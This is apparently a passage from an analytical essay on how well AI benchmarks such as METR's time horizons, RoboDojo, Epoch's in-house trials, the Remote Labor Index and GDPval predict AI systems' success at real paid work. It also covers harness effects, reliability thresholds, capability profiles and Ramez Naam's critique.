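Ord's model therefore predicts that every AI model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for recent AI models show a much larger drop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's figures predate its March 2026 correction, but even reducing the 50% horizon by 20% and leaving the 80% horizon unchanged would raise the ratio only to 0.12.

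Differences between tasks could explain the gap. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 44 minutes and to 50% at 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15, even though the chance of failure per minute is constant within each group of tasks. METR found that models always pass some tasks and always fail others of the same length, which suggests that real tasks do differ in this way.

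The ratio also depends on the curve METR fits. Under this logistic curve, the ratio equals 0.25^(1/β), where β is the steepness. A β of 1.2 gives Ord's ratio, and a β of 0.58 gives the ratio for Opus 4.5. A few failures on very easy tasks can change the ratio a lot. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from about a tenth to about a quarter, fairly close to Ord's figure of a third.

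METR's data therefore neither confirm the constant-failure model nor clearly refute it. For a buyer who needs 80% reliability, a measured 80% horizon is a better guide than a third of the 50% figure. Many buyers need 99% reliability, but METR reports no horizon for that level. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Harnesses and bodies

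A model can fail at long tasks in one environment because its errors accumulate. Its success can also change when only the interface changes. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when its harness kept the model's earlier reasoning as well as its notes.

The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. The software company MindStudio points out that keeping the reasoning is arguably realistic if products such as ChatGPT do so. But it objects that OpenAI's launch chart put Astra's 99.9% next to older models' scores from tests run under less favourable conditions. An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same harness, or at least put similar effort into finding a good one for each. Predicting how well a product will perform requires the harness that customers will use.

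A body is a more demanding interface. Someone who loses their legs can think as well as before but reach fewer goals, while a language model given control of a robot is in the reverse situation, since it gains limbs. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

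The 61% result is impressive for a model that was not designed to control a robot. But the same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning, so playing unfamiliar games perfectly did not mean it could reliably control an unfamiliar robot. The 61% is also a weak predictor of success on a new task, because it covers only ten tasks and the model might succeed nearly always at some and hardly ever at others.

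Results for other models confirm that progress in one environment need not match progress in another. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. Hindustan Times gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
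| RoboDojo (robot control) | 64.9 | 29.8 | Not given |

Gemini 4 Carbon is the weakest of the three at coding and the strongest at business workflows. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by about four points at coding but has more than twice its score on RoboDojo, the robotics test. Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% on the coding test and 27.6% on RoboDojo, so Fable 5.2 made a moderate gain at coding and a much larger one on RoboDojo. The harness doesn't explain the differences on RoboDojo, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that it ran the language models on the same one. Anthropic adds that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

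### Epoch's trial on its own work

The most direct way to test whether a model can do a job is to have it try. Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, has done this with its own staff's work.

The first attempt, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), covered three tasks that people at Epoch had done. The researcher Anson Ho chose tasks that called for planning, creativity and taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it on their own. The agents failed all three.

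In the next round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools. Epoch scored the results with rubrics based on what it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They did better at clearly defined tasks,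 such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style when it designed a graphic, but it included too much information to communicate anything well, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, although those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

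The index gives a fair idea of which models will do relatively well, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it in October and also shared the lead in the trial. But no score on the index corresponds to work that Epoch would accept, so a top score shows only that a model is ahead of the others.

The trial is also limited because its tasks come from a single research organisation and Epoch chose which ones to include. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the score will understate how much of the staff's work AI can do.

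### Other tests of paid work

A model that meets most of the criteria for a piece of work may rarely meet all of them. If a task has ten independent criteria and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. The same pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis benchmark of 91 tasks that imitate projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria overall but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

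The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate when the benchmark came out was 2.5%. The newer models also had a stronger harness, which accounts for part of the increase.

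GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, now has a second version that OpenAI uses internally, with longer assignments based on projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor and wrote 22% fewer tokens. This is a clear improvement, but the difference in scores doesn't show whether a client would accept either model's work.

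The same article reports that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports. This could happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 91%. It could also happen if Astra always got 62.5% of the questions right and always got the others wrong. Its average success rate would then be only 62.5%, but a company could rely on it for the questions it gets right, provided the company knew which they were.

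*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks: the Remote Labor Index, the first GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

Benchmark developers also disagree about which work to include. GDPx is a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by the benchmark's developers, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), argues against choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering, so the overall ranking would mislead an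 employer choosing a model for programming.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's time horizons come from tasks that a program can mark, and METR lists several other ways in which these tasks differ from ordinary work, which Witkin quotes in a critique of METR's chart. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. Accumulated errors matter less when the model can recover by trying something else, but some mistakes in ordinary work can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong figures to a client.

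METR has some evidence that these differences matter. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's November 2026 update also found that models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that its researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also varied with the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. A manager who knew only the overall average would trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with writing serving code.

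These tasks differ in more than the amount of judgement they need, so the gap between 79% and 25% does not isolate the effect of judgement. But some weaknesses have little to do with solving hard problems. Zvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. The evidence is one reviewer's impression and a selection of mostly negative user feedback. If the review is right, a test that states its goal exactly would miss Astra's main weakness.

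### Matching profiles to jobs

If an overall score hides such differences, a capability profile might predict better. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to match AI systems with jobs in this way. They chose 18 basic capabilities in four families: memory, executive control (planning and managing attention), the understanding of objects and space, and social communication. Their method has three stages:

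1. Rate benchmark items from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability they demand, using rubrics like those of Zhou and colleagues, and infer each AI system's capability levels from its results.
2. Ask employees how important each capability is for their own work.
3. Weight the system's levels by their importance to produce a suitability score.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and surveyed 410 employees in six occupational fields. This division makes sense because employees know what their work involves but may be poor judges of what a new model can do. When a new model comes out, a company can also update the system's profile without surveying its staff again.

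The AI systems' results varied more between capabilities than between model families, and different workplace activities relied on much the same core capabilities. The method may therefore be more useful for finding weaknesses that most models share than for choosing between suppliers.

A high suitability score also doesn't guarantee that a system can do the work, because employees rated how important each capability is and not how much of it they need. Suppose a task depends on memory, reasoning and spatial understanding, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, and requires at least level 2 in each. These are weighted averages for two invented systems:

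| System | Memory | Reasoning | Spatial understanding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

System A has the higher score but falls below the minimum in spatial understanding, so System B is the better choice. Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate the demands of real workplace tasks directly, but this would take employees too long, and few suitable collections of such tasks exist.

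Prunty and colleagues tested whether their method could recover the capabilities of synthetic agents. The test supports the profiles, but it does not show that the suitability scores predict success at work. A company could check whether they do by piloting some tasks with high scores and some with low ones. Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants for a trial period.

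Their most useful point may be that a company should care about predictability as well as the success rate. Suppose one system succeeds on 90% of invoices and fails at random, while another succeeds on 80% but fails only on handwritten ones. The company can send handwritten invoices to its staff and leave the rest to the second system, whereas someone would have to check every invoice the first system handles.

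### Naam's case against the graphs

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses success rates that OpenAI and Google published for tasks inside their own companies. By Naam's reading, models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

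Naam compares these lengths with 80% time horizons predicted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the length for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the length for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

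Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Naam mentions an estimate that experts may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave the predictions three to four times too long.

The long horizons in Naam's comparison are also extrapolated from the index rather than measured, because for most of 2026 METR could not reliably measure the strongest models with the tasks it had. They are better evidence against extending METR's chart than against the chart itself. METR has never claimed that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

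The 80% threshold makes the practical horizons look especially short. At OpenAI, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, eight or nine times Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam adjusted only one of these figures. The ratio is close to the one METR found for Opus 4.5, so reliability falls steeply on longer tasks both on the benchmark and at work.

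Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to assess. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October. If success follows a logistic curve, the 50% horizon became about 2.4 times as long with a slope β of 1.2, or six times as long with a β of 0.58. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as their trust in the agents grows, which would lower the success rate even if the agents were improving.

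Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR put the true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This weakens the inference that models with short horizons have small effects. Anthropic's researchers use the models mostly as assistants, and an assistant that is unreliable on its own can still save an expert a lot of time.

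But the finding doesn't show that benchmarks predict practical work, because METR measured the acceleration with an index of benchmarks. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

Naam is right that people shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of a job they can give an AI without checking its work. The evidence that practical progress is slow is weaker, because it covers only a few months at one company.

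### When compositional skill matters

None of these trials measured compositional reasoning separately, so there is no direct estimate of how well it predicts success at work. The closest statistical evidence is Zhu's finding that a single general factor predicted models' scores on professional benchmarks almost as well as three factors did. That finding does not isolate compositional reasoning, and it concerns test scores rather than success at work. The individual cases do suggest where compositional reasoning is likely to help.

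Capability should matter most when the situation is new but made of familiar parts, and the goal is clear. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model worked out from the keyboard's existing software how to change the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, which worked the first time. The model could not have retrieved the whole solution if nobody had written it down, but it presumably knew a great deal about code, USB devices and simple games.

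Composition matters much less in a familiar environment. Under the LessWrong scheme, success there depends on how good a system's existing models are, no matter how it got them. For example, a system that has learned to make Epoch's basic charts reliably can keep doing so without solving a new problem each time, but only as long as the job stays the same. A test of novel puzzles would be a poor way to choose a system for that job.

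In other cases, better composition would not remove the main obstacle. Mollick also told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The plan combines many kinds of knowledge, but its earnings depend on whether people subscribe.

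Poor learning can also limit competence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems improve with experience at a complex board game, and reports that they struggle to do so. A model may understand the rules and combine them well within a single game, yet gain little from earlier games. This contrasts with the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to learn within one short game.

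An evaluator can find out what limits a system by changing one condition at a time. For Epoch's cluttered graphic, the evaluator could give Fable 5.1 an explicit brief, such as "show one comparison and leave out the rest". If the new graphic is good, the model's problem was inferring the house style from examples. If it is still cluttered, the evaluator could show the model an image of the chart and ask for corrections. An improvement would then suggest that the model could design an acceptable chart but had not checked how its first one looked.
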